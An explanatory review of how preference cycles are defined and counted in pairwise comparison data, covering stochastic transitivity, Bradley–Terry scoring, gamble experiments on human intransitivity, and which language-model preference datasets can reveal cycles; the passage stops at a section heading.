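# Measured intransitivity in human and AI-judge preference data for language models

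## What a preference cycle is and how violations are counted

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better. A preference cycle is a set of these comparisons in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or a longer loop of the same kind, so no ranking can agree with all of them. In work on language models, the items are usually two responses to the same prompt, and the judge is either a human annotator or an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a human. Developers use these comparisons to train and rank language models. The standard methods for both give each item a single score, so they cannot represent a cycle.

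Pairwise comparisons can form cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, reviewed earlier counts for LLM judges and found that cycles are common, vary between models and tasks, and are more frequent with weaker judges. Cycles don't necessarily mean that a judge lacks a consistent ranking, because a judge that has one will still produce surprisingly many cycles if it is slightly unreliable.

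### From comparisons to scores

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then collect pairwise preferences and fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, drops the separate reward model but keeps the same assumption about how rewards turn into preferences.

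Annotators often supply more detail than this process uses. *Preference Data*, Lambert's textbook chapter on how developers gather these judgements, describes interfaces where annotators mark how much better one response is. One early interface used an eight-point scale with no midpoint. Its developers still reduced each answer to a binary signal before training the reward model. Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, also lets them declare a tie.

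The assumption that links scores to votes is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item one score, r, and makes the probability of choosing A over B a logistic function of the score difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, and a lead of about 1.1 gives 0.75. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that the same scoring model underlies both reward models and evaluations that use LLM judges. In a ranking of language models, each model takes the place of a response and gets one score for all its contests.

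Giving each item a single score rules out cycles in the underlying preference, because if r_A is larger than r_B and r_B is larger than r_C, then r_A is larger than r_C. Individual votes may contradict the scores, and the model treats those votes as chance. If the underlying preference were cyclic, training would have no best response to aim at. Raheja and Pochhi describe one alternative goal for that case, Nash learning, which looks for a way of responding that no alternative beats more than half the time.

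### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

People and language models do not always give the same answer twice, so the basic quantity is the choice probability: the probability that a judge, or a population of judges, picks A over B. Researchers estimate it from repeated comparisons. Transitivity then comes in three strengths, which He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, set out formally. Suppose that P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 0.5. Then

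- weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) ≥ 0.5;
- moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) ≥ min{P(A over B), P(B over C)};
- strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) ≥ max{P(A over B), P(B over C)}.

The conditions must hold for every choice of three items. Strong implies moderate, and moderate implies weak. (He and Natenzon work with a slightly stricter moderate condition that excludes one borderline case, but no finite data set can tell the two versions apart.)

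Suppose a judge picks A over B with probability 0.8, B over C with probability 0.7, and A over C with probability 0.6. These preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which requires the last probability to be at least 0.5. They violate the moderate form, which requires at least 0.7, and the strong form, which requires at least 0.8. They still contain no cycle, because the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority choice in every pair.

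Only a failure of the weak form is a cycle among majority choices. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) states that the weak form holds exactly when the options can be scored so that A scores at least as high as B whenever P(A over B) is at least 0.5. These scores match the direction of every majority but not necessarily the percentages.

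Strong transitivity can fail for ordinary reasons. In an old example that He and Natenzon retell, a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper then brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child always takes it over the plain bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony just as consistently. Psychologists found the same pattern in 1969 when they asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. Participants chose it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape and 67% of the time over the one with a different shape, and they split evenly between the two equal rectangles. Strong transitivity would require them to choose the larger rectangle at least 85% of the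 time in both comparisons.

The strong form of transitivity can fail just because similar items are easier to compare than dissimilar ones. Two drafts of an answer that differ by one sentence are similar in much the same way as the two bicycles, so there is no reason to expect language model responses to satisfy the strong form.

The weak form has the opposite fault, since it allows a judge to pick A over B and B over C 95% of the time each, but A over C only 51% of the time. The moderate form is much stricter. He and Natenzon counted the ways each form allows the choice probabilities to be ordered, from the most decisive pair to the least. The moderate form allows two thirds of the orderings that the weak form allows for three items, under a quarter for four, and under one in seventeen for five.

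### The Bradley–Terry model against the strong form

A Bradley–Terry judge always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then the score differences A − B and B − C are both zero or positive. Their sum is the difference A − C, which is therefore at least as large as either. Because the logistic function is increasing, P(A over C) is at least as large as both P(A over B) and P(B over C).

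Under Bradley–Terry, the probabilities for two pairs determine the third exactly, because the odds multiply. If a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and B to C with probability 0.7 (odds of 7 to 3), the odds of preferring A to C are 28 to 3, a probability of about 0.90. Strong stochastic transitivity requires only that this probability be at least 0.8. A judge with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.85 therefore satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but departs from Bradley–Terry.

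A curve other than the logistic one might fit that judge's preferences, but some preferences fit no curve. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. Buyers pick car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 every time. If each car had a single score, the first two figures would make the gap between cars 1 and 2 larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. The gap between cars 1 and 3 would then be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as reliably as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 only 7/8 of the time, while car 2 always beats car 4.

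These probabilities can arise from reasonable choices. Shah and colleagues obtain them from buyers who always take the more economical car when the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise choose by comfort. A single score cannot represent both criteria, so a poor fit to Bradley–Terry is much weaker evidence than a cycle.

A random utility model adds a random error to each item's score and picks the item with the higher total. Chawla and colleagues write that all such models satisfy the strong form, which is true under their definition, where the errors are independent and identically distributed. The strong form can fail when the errors are correlated. He and Natenzon show that a classic model with correlated normal errors guarantees only the moderate form. A violation of the strong form therefore rules out independent, identically distributed noise around one set of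 scores, but not other kinds of noise.

### What chance alone produces

Most data sets contain one or a few votes per pair. A single vote is one draw from a choice probability, so three single votes can form a cycle even when the underlying probabilities are transitive.

The simplest baseline is a judge who flips a coin for each pair. Three pairs with two outcomes each give eight equally likely patterns. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so the judge produces a cycle 25% of the time. The other 75% of triples look transitive even though the judge has no preferences, which means that a low count of cycles does not prove that an ordering lies behind the votes. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) proved related results for people who choose by various random procedures, showing that their choices among three alternatives are transitive with fairly high probability.

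For a more realistic baseline, take a true Bradley–Terry judge who picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.6 each. The odds are 1.5 and 1.5, their product is 2.25, and P(A over C) is 2.25/3.25, or 0.692. If the three votes are independent, the chance of a cycle is

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) + P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)
= 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.692 ≈ 0.22

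This judge gives each response one fixed score and has no violations, yet it produces cycles in about 22% of triples. The sum is the three-item case of a formula that *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) uses for the expected number of cycles in comparisons of any number of items. The table applies the formula to several judges.

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Strictest condition satisfied | Cycles with one vote per pair |
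|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Bradley–Terry | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.692 | Bradley–Terry | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.941 | Bradley–Terry | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 | Bradley–Terry | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.85 | strong | 13.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | weak | 26% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | none | 26% |

The cycle rate depends mostly on how close the items are in quality. Among Bradley–Terry judges, it ranges from 2% to 25% even though their underlying preferences are always transitive. A researcher who compares responses of similar quality will find more cycles than one who compares good responses with bad ones, but this difference is not evidence that the underlying preferences are less transitive.

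In the last two rows, one judge's majority choices fit a ranking and the other's form a cycle, but single votes from each judge produce cycles in 26% of triples. That rate therefore cannot distinguish between the two judges.

If votes are independent, a cycle rate clearly above 25% means that the moderate form fails somewhere, and the strong form with it. Let q be the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C). If a judge satisfies the moderate form, a cycle is most likely when P(A over C) is as low as the condition permits, which is q. The formula above then reduces to q(1 − q), which never exceeds 25%. A rate below 25% doesn't show whether either form holds.

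The direction of the cycles is also informative. Under Bradley–Terry, cycles running A, B, C are always as likely as cycles running C, B, A, because the odds around the loop cancel. In the Bradley–Terry calculation, each direction has a probability of about 0.11. The judge with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 produces cycles in one direction 22% of the time and in the other 4% of the time.

Repeated votes distinguish cycles caused by noise from cycles in a judge's underlying preferences. Suppose the Bradley–Terry judge with preference probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.692 votes several times on each pair, and an analyst records only the majority verdict. The share of cycles falls from 22% with one vote per pair to 19% with three, about 10% with eleven and below 0.1% with 101. For a judge who violates weak stochastic transitivity, the share rises towards 100% as votes are added.

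### Statistics and the data they need

The most common statistic is the per-triple rate, the share of three-item sets whose comparisons form a cycle. An analyst can compute it from each item's number of wins, without inspecting every triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others, and an item with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up over all items gives the number of triples without a cycle, and the remaining triples are cycles. If four responses have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, two of the four triples have an item that beats both others, and the other two are cycles.

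The statisticians Kendall and Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistency in 1940. They divided the number of cyclic triples by the largest number possible and subtracted the result from 1, so 1 means no cycles and 0 means as many as possible. The maximum share of triples that can be cyclic depends on the size of the set. It is 100% for three items and 50% for four or five, and Pokharel and colleagues show that it falls towards 25% as the set grows. A judge who flips coins produces 25% on average, whatever the size. In a large set, such a judge is therefore nearly as cyclic as possible, and a per-triple rate of 20% is close to the maximum. Among isolated triples, where the maximum is 100%, the same rate is far from it.

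The per-set rate is the share of larger sets, such as all responses to one prompt, that contain at least one cycle. Checking every triple in a set is enough to tell whether it contains one. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya note that once the judge has compared every pair, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The per-set rate rises with the size of the set because a larger set has more triples that could form a cycle, so rates for sets of different sizes are not comparable.

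The per-set and per-triple rates can differ greatly in how they count a single reversed pair. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a perfect ranking of the numbers 0 to 101 with one pair reversed. Reversing 0 and 2 creates one cyclic triple, while reversing 0 and 101 creates 100, one for each number in between. Each case is a single vote away from perfect order, and each counts as one set with a cycle, but the per-triple rate is 100 times higher in the second case.

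Both rates can be computed only when the judge has compared every pair within a triple or set, which excludes much of the data. If annotators see only two responses per prompt, there are no triples, so no cycle can appear. If a researcher collects each pair with probability 0.5, only one triple in eight is complete; with probability 0.1, it is one in a thousand. Pokharel and colleagues show that the complete triples still give an unbiased estimate, as long as the choice of pairs did not depend on the outcomes.

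Ties complicate the count further. If A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C, whoever counts violations must decide whether that triple is inconsistent. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the Kendall–Smith approach to such cases. With four items, all four triples can be inconsistent when ties are allowed, compared with at most two when every choice is strict. Rates computed with and without ties are therefore different measurements.

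Triples from the same set share votes, so they aren't independent, but the usual error-bar formula for a percentage assumes they are. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya proved that the formula gives the right order of magnitude for a judge that flips coins, but that for nearly any other random judge the number of violations varies far more than the formula implies, and the gap widens as the set grows.

A graded deviation measures how far the choice probabilities lie from those permitted by a fitted model or a transitivity condition, rather than counting cycles. Chawla and colleagues take the shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, max{P(A over B), P(B over C)} − P(A over C), set it to zero where it is negative, and average over triples. A judge with P(A over B) = 0.8, P(B over C) = 0.7 and P(A over C) = 0.6 has a shortfall of 0.2. Because negative values are set to zero, sampling error alone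 pushes the average above zero, so an observed value means little without an estimate of what a transitive judge would score with the same number of votes.

Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* splits average preference strengths into a part that follows from one score per item and a circular part. The method is for numerical comparisons, but the idea carries over to log-odds, which under Bradley–Terry must sum to zero around any loop. If A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.7 and A beats C with probability 0.6, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to about 1.8. The effect on the ranking depends on how large the circular part is relative to the score part. In the paper's three-item example, neighbouring scores are α apart and the circular part has size β. Any β above zero violates the one-score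 model, but strong transitivity holds as long as α is more than 2β, and weak transitivity holds as long as α is more than β/2. A cycle appears only when α is below β/2, so preferences can have a circular part without forming a cycle.

This is one reason counting cycles is an insensitive test of the Bradley–Terry model. In the simulations in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), the Kendall–Smith test had limited power to detect that a one-score model was wrong, because it treats each triple separately. A test that pooled information from all comparisons did much better.

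Every probabilistic test needs choice probabilities, which are normally estimated from repeated votes on each pair. With 100 votes on a nearly even pair, the standard error is still 0.05, and a full comparison of 50 items has 1,225 pairs. For language models, Song and colleagues avoid repeated votes by reading the probability that the model assigns to each of the two answer labels as its first token, rescaled to sum to 1. This works only if the model gives its verdict immediately and the researcher can see its output probabilities, so they left out closed commercial models. The probability is also exact only for the prompt used, and a different wording can change it.

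### Four explanations for a cycle

The simplest explanation for cycles is noise, meaning that the judge has one ordering but some votes deviate from it at random. If so, cycles should occur mostly among items of similar quality, their rate should match a baseline such as the 22% above, and they should disappear from the majority verdicts as votes accumulate.

The judging procedure can also create cycles. Suppose an LLM judge has such an extreme position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, that it always picks the first of two equally good responses. If a researcher presents A before B, B before C and C before A, the judge will produce the same cycle however many times the comparisons are repeated. Showing each pair in both orders exposes the bias, because every pair then splits evenly. Chawla and colleagues list prompt wording and option labels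 as further sources of the same problem.

Cycles can also come from a mixture of orderings, in which each vote follows a consistent ranking but not always the same one. The classic case is Condorcet's voting paradox, from 1785. Three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a data set takes each vote from a randomly chosen member of this group, one triple in three will be a cycle, although no member has a cyclic preference. If one member judges all three pairs, there will be no cycles. The number of cycles therefore depends heavily on whether the votes in a triple come from the same annotator.

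A single judge's choices can also come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a professor who always chooses the nearest of three meeting places, A, B and C, but teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her choices are consistent on any given day, but over a term they form a majority cycle in which she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Mixtures cannot produce every pattern of choices, and psychologists have derived inequalities on the choice probabilities that test whether a mixture could explain them.

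The remaining possibility is that one judge's settled preferences are cyclic. Raheja and Pochhi attribute cycles in human preferences to different attributes deciding different comparisons. For example, suppose response A is short and has three errors, B is longer and has two, and C is the longest and has one. Suppose also that a judge prefers the shorter response when the error counts differ by one, but the more accurate response when they differ by two. Then A beats B and B beats C on length, but C beats A on accuracy. This judge gives the same three answers on every repetition, in either presentation order and on any day. A researcher who wants to claim that a judge has cyclic preferences has to show this consistency, because a cycle in the recorded votes is equally expected under the other three explanations.

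## Choices between gambles: do individual people have cyclic preferences?

Psychologists have tested whether individual people have stable cyclic preferences mainly by asking them to choose between gambles. A simple gamble has only two attributes, the prize and the chance of winning it, and an experimenter can set both exactly. The best-known positive result dates from 1969, and researchers still disagree about what it shows.

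### Tversky's experiment

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky asked whether he could deliberately produce reliable preference cycles, not whether people are transitive in general. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize with a stated probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
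| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made a difference of one twenty-fourth of the disc hard to see, unlike a 25-cent difference in the prize. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and choose the larger prize, but choose the better chance once the difference was large enough to notice. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder.

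Gambles a, c and e show how the rule produces a cycle. Suppose a person ignores any difference in probability of 2/24 or less.

- Between a and c, the chances differ by 2/24. The person ignores this and takes a, which pays 50 cents more.
- Between c and e, the chances again differ by 2/24, so the person takes c.
- Between a and e, the chances differ by 4/24. The person notices this and takes e.

So a beats c, c beats e, and e beats a, although the person has followed one rule throughout.

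Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates. He kept the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but took e over a. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair four times per session, making 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers.

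Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that majority choices contain no cycle. Tversky's significance test rejected the condition for five people. All the violations ran in the predicted direction, whereas random choices would have produced violations equally in both directions. The first participant chose a over c in 70% of trials and c over e in 60%, but a over e in only 15%. Another participant described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

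In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected participants, this time 15 out of 36, and adjusted the applicants' profiles to the difference in ability that each participant seemed to notice. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of triples. The best-fitting choice probabilities without majority cycles predicted cycles in 19.9% of triples, and the semiorder predicted 30.2%.

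Because Tversky selected people who already showed the pattern, neither experiment measures how common it is. The pattern depends on the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 new students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability and eight when he shrank the steps in the prize.

### One person with several orderings

Regenwetter and colleagues objected to inferring preferences from majority choices. Tversky said that a person prefers A to B if they choose A more than half the time. But Condorcet's paradox can occur within one person, as with the professor who picks the nearest meeting place. A person might rank three of the gambles in the order a, c, e on a third of trials, c, e, a on another third, and e, a, c on the rest. They would then choose a over c, c over e, and e over a two thirds of the time each. Chawla and colleagues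 later fitted mixtures of such rankings to the choices of language models.

A violation of weak stochastic transitivity is therefore not enough to show a cyclic preference. A better test must identify choice probabilities that no mixture of orderings could produce.

### The triangle inequality

For any single ordering of A, B and C, each of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "A is above C" scores 1 if true and 0 if false. The total is the sum of the first two scores minus the third.

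The result is at most 1 for every ordering of A, B and C. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, and the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If A is above B or B is above C, but not both, the result is 1 or 0. If neither is true, C is above A, and the result is 0.

In a mixture, each choice probability is the average of the matching score over the orderings, weighted by how often each occurs. An average of numbers that never exceed 1 cannot exceed 1 either, so every mixture satisfies the triangle inequality:

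P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For the 2/3 cycle, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. For a cycle in which each option beats the next 90% of the time, the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, so no mixture of orderings can produce that cycle.

Choices can also fail this test without forming a majority cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a person who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity holds, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. A mixture would require the person to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity does guarantee the inequality. If P(A over C) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, subtracting it from their sum leaves at most the larger one, which cannot exceed 1.

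With five or fewer options and no ties, the triangle inequalities are also sufficient, meaning that if all of them hold, some mixture of orderings fits the probabilities. Five gambles give 20 inequalities. With six or more options, further conditions are needed.

### Tversky's data and a new experiment

Tversky's first participant is over the limit, at 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, a person whose true probabilities satisfy the inequality can exceed the limit by chance. The usual chi-squared test gives wrong answers when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities, so Regenwetter and colleagues used a test designed for that case. For this participant it gave a p-value of 0.34. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one inequality, but the result was significant for only one of them (p = 0.01) and borderline for another (p = 0.05). Iverson and Falmagne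 had already corrected the same statistical fault in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 data sets that pooled choices from many people. Twelve violated an inequality, four of them significantly. These results are weak evidence about individuals, because pooled choices could easily satisfy the inequalities even if the group's members had cycles in opposite directions.

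Their own experiment tested individuals. They recruited 18 students without screening them and had each choose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars. The gambles in the second all had an expected value of $8.80, and the third offered prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Of the resulting 54 data sets, 18 violated an inequality, but only two violations were statistically significant.

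Regenwetter and colleagues point out that a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 2.7 failures in 54 tests, more than the two observed. But 5% is the highest rate expected by chance, and people whose true probabilities are well inside the limits should fail less often. Both failures also came from the same participant, each with a p-value below 0.01. The results fit one person in 18 having cyclic preferences about as well as they fit nobody having them.

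The test might also have missed mild cycles. To measure its power, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated choices from 1,000 sets of probabilities drawn at random from outside the limits, and the test rejected 76.6% of them. The random draws include both large and small departures, so this average is a poor guide to how often the test would detect a departure as small as the one in Tversky's first participant.

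A person who passes may still have cyclic preferences. Someone with a settled cycle who makes a mistake on a third of the trials produces the same 2/3 probabilities as the three orderings, and so passes. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture including cyclic preferences could also fit their data, but they prefer the transitive mixture because it is simpler and already fits.

Counting cycles would not have identified the participant who failed. Regenwetter and colleagues also grouped each person's first choices on all ten pairs, then their second choices, and so on, which gave 200 triples per data set to check for cycles. This participant had 29 cyclic triples in one failed data set and 46 in the other. The data sets that passed had between 0 and 55, and twelve of them had more than 29.

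Failing the triangle inequality also does not prove that a preference is cyclic. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a person with the fixed ordering A, B, C who makes mistakes 5% of the time on A against B and on B against C, but 25% of the time on A against C. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which violates the inequality even though the person's ordering contains no cycle.

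### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore also measured how long each choice took. Their method relies on the well-established findings that people make fewer mistakes on easy choices and make those choices faster. If mistakes cause most cycles, most cycles should include at least one slow choice.

They checked this in data from two earlier experiments. In the first, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people chose one gamble from each of 20 pairs, 12 times in each of four conditions. In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people in a brain scanner chose from each of 10 pairs 20 times. Majority choices formed cycles in 21% of the possible loops in the first experiment and 15% in the second. In 54% of the cycles in the first experiment and 90% in the second, every choice was faster on average than the person's median.

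The full method starts from a model of a single choice. On each trial, the person has a momentary strength of preference between A and B. If it is positive the person picks A, and if it is negative the person picks B. The further it is from zero, the faster the choice. The underlying preference is the average strength over all trials, and noise is whatever moves single trials away from that average. An experimenter cannot observe the strength but can observe the choice and the time. The method concludes that the person prefers A to B if, for every time limit t,

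P(the person picks A within t) ≥ P(the person picks B within t)

with a strict inequality for at least one t. This works because a choice within the time limit is one whose strength was above some level s in either direction. The condition therefore means that strengths above +s are at least as common as strengths below −s, whatever the level. Adding this up over all levels shows that the average strength is positive. The argument needs the noise to average zero but makes no assumption about its shape.

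If the condition holds for A over B, B over C and C over A, the average strengths form a cycle. No set of scores could produce such a cycle, even if the scores changed on every trial, because the average differences between scores must sum to zero around a loop.

The example of three equally likely orderings shows what response times add. Suppose the first gamble in each ordering gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the third gets 0. Gamble a then beats c by 1 point in two of the orderings, and c beats a by 2 points in the other. Most choices are for a, but the fastest are for c, where the point gap is larger, so c is ahead at short time limits. The condition therefore fails, and the method does not count the loop as a cycle.

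Two people in the scanner experiment had majority cycles. Participant 26 chose a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475 in 55% of trials, the $475 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 80%, and the $450 gamble over the $500 one in 60%. The last pair failed the timing condition, so this cycle remains unexplained. Participant 27 chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over the $450 one in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. All three pairs met the timing condition, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a genuinely cyclic preference.

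| Average per person | 60-person experiment | 30-person experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices where the method identifies a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Loops where it identifies every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops that are cycles | 19% | 14% |
| Share of all majority cycles that it confirms | 19% | 40% |

The third row gives the main result, but its percentages cover only loops where the method could identify every preference. Confirmed cycles make up roughly 4% of all possible loops in the first experiment and 6% to 8% in the second. Most of the remaining majority cycles could be either noise or genuine.

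Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the confirmed cycles. Their conclusion assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. The professor described earlier always picks the nearest meeting place but teaches in a different building each day. If she answers equally quickly however large the difference in distance, every pair in her 2/3 cycle meets the timing condition. The method would classify her preference as cyclic, although she has a consistent ranking every day.

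Sampling error is a second concern. The proof applies to a person's true distribution of response times, but the experiments provide only 12 to 20 choices per pair in each experimental condition, split between two options. The percentages in the table count every loop where the estimated distributions meet the proof's requirement, so some confirmed cycles may be due to chance.

An earlier version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), lists the most common confirmed cycles. In the 60-person experiment, the top ten all came from a set of gambles with prizes only $1.27 apart, not from the set with wider gaps. This version suggests that people accept a series of small trade-offs but reject the large one they add up to. However, sampling error would also produce cycles mostly among the closest gambles.

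The cycles also run in different directions, so they do not suggest a single mechanism. In the most common three-gamble cycle in the 60-person experiment, people chose the better chance of winning when the gambles were close and the larger prize when they were further apart, which is the reverse of Tversky's rule. Several common cycles in the scanner experiment follow his rule.

### Later tests and replies

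Birnbaum questioned a different assumption made by Regenwetter and colleagues, that a person draws a new ordering for every choice. In his approach, a person keeps one set of preferences throughout a block of trials, makes random errors, and may have different preferences in the next block. Orderings drawn afresh for each choice can produce a cycle within a block, as with Condorcet's voters, but a single ordering can do so only through errors. A person with a settled cyclic preference would show the same cycle in block after block. Choice probabilities are averaged over blocks, so these differences can't be seen in them.

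Tests of this kind have found few cyclic preferences. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 experiment, tested for a cycle that could arise if people notice that one gamble is plainly better than another only when the comparison is simple. Very few participants, if any, had truly intransitive preferences. The responses were also not independent of each other, contrary to a key assumption of standard random preference models. In earlier experiments, Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder, so Tversky's rule poorly describes how most people choose between gambles.

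The strongest recent evidence for cycles comes from a 2018 experiment by Butler and Pogrebna, who modelled their lotteries on nontransitive dice. In a set of these dice, each die beats the next more often than not, and the last beats the first. For some sets of lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of choices. Birnbaum reanalysed the data with a model that allows for errors and still found significant violations of transitivity, but the violations did not match the explanation based on dice. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that this reanalysis generally supported the original evidence. In a later analysis, Birnbaum found that seven of 22 participants showed intransitive patterns at least some of the time.

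Estimates of how many people have cyclic preferences also depend on which models researchers compare. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter analyzed the data from the 30-person scanner experiment and found that models allowing intransitivity best described seven participants, a fixed ordering with errors eight, and a mixture of orderings six. Ranyard and colleagues later fitted the same data with a model based on differences between attributes, which described 14 of the 30 well. Because the number doubled when the model changed, these data are better evidence that some people have cyclic preferences than of how many do.

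## Human votes in language-model preference datasets

In the gamble experiments, each person made the same choice at least a dozen times. Developers who collect human preferences for language models rarely ask annotators to repeat a choice, because they need judgements on many different prompts and a second vote on the same pair costs as much as a first vote on a new one. Most of their datasets therefore could not reveal a preference cycle even if every annotator had one.

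### What each dataset records

Counting cycles requires human votes on all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt, which few of the main human datasets include.

| Dataset | What people did | Can votes on one prompt form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chose the better of two replies in a conversation | No, there is only one pair |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT data | Ranked four to nine responses | Not within one person's ranking |
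| OpenAI's summarisation comparisons | Chose between two summaries of the same post | Only where the pairs happen to link three summaries |
| MultiPref | Chose between two responses, with several people judging each pair | Only where the pairs happen to link three responses |
| Nvidia's HelpSteer2 | Scored each response on numerical scales | No, scores always form an order |
| PRISM | Scored two to four answers on one screen | No, scores always form an order |
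| SHP-2 | Voted forum comments up or down | No, the pairs follow the comments' scores |
| MT-Bench human votes | Compared six models' answers to 80 fixed questions | Yes, where the votes cover all three pairs |
| Chatbot Arena | Wrote a prompt and compared two unnamed models | No, but pooled votes on the models can |

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, set the pattern for collecting several responses per prompt. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, an annotator ranks four to nine responses, and the developers turn each ranking into 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) points out that training data built this way are transitive. This doesn't show that the annotators' own preferences are transitive, because someone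 who would choose cyclically between pairs still has to put the responses in some order when asked for a ranking.

Even a large preference dataset cannot reveal intransitivity if its collection method rules out cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions. At most about 50,000 of them come from people who compared two answers directly. The rest come from SHP-2, whose developers took comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange and counted one as preferred to another if it had a higher score despite being posted later. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, these preferences cannot form a cycle. Jahan and colleagues tested transitivity only for three LLM judges, which violated it at rates between 4.7% and 15.3%.

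### What the MT-Bench votes can test

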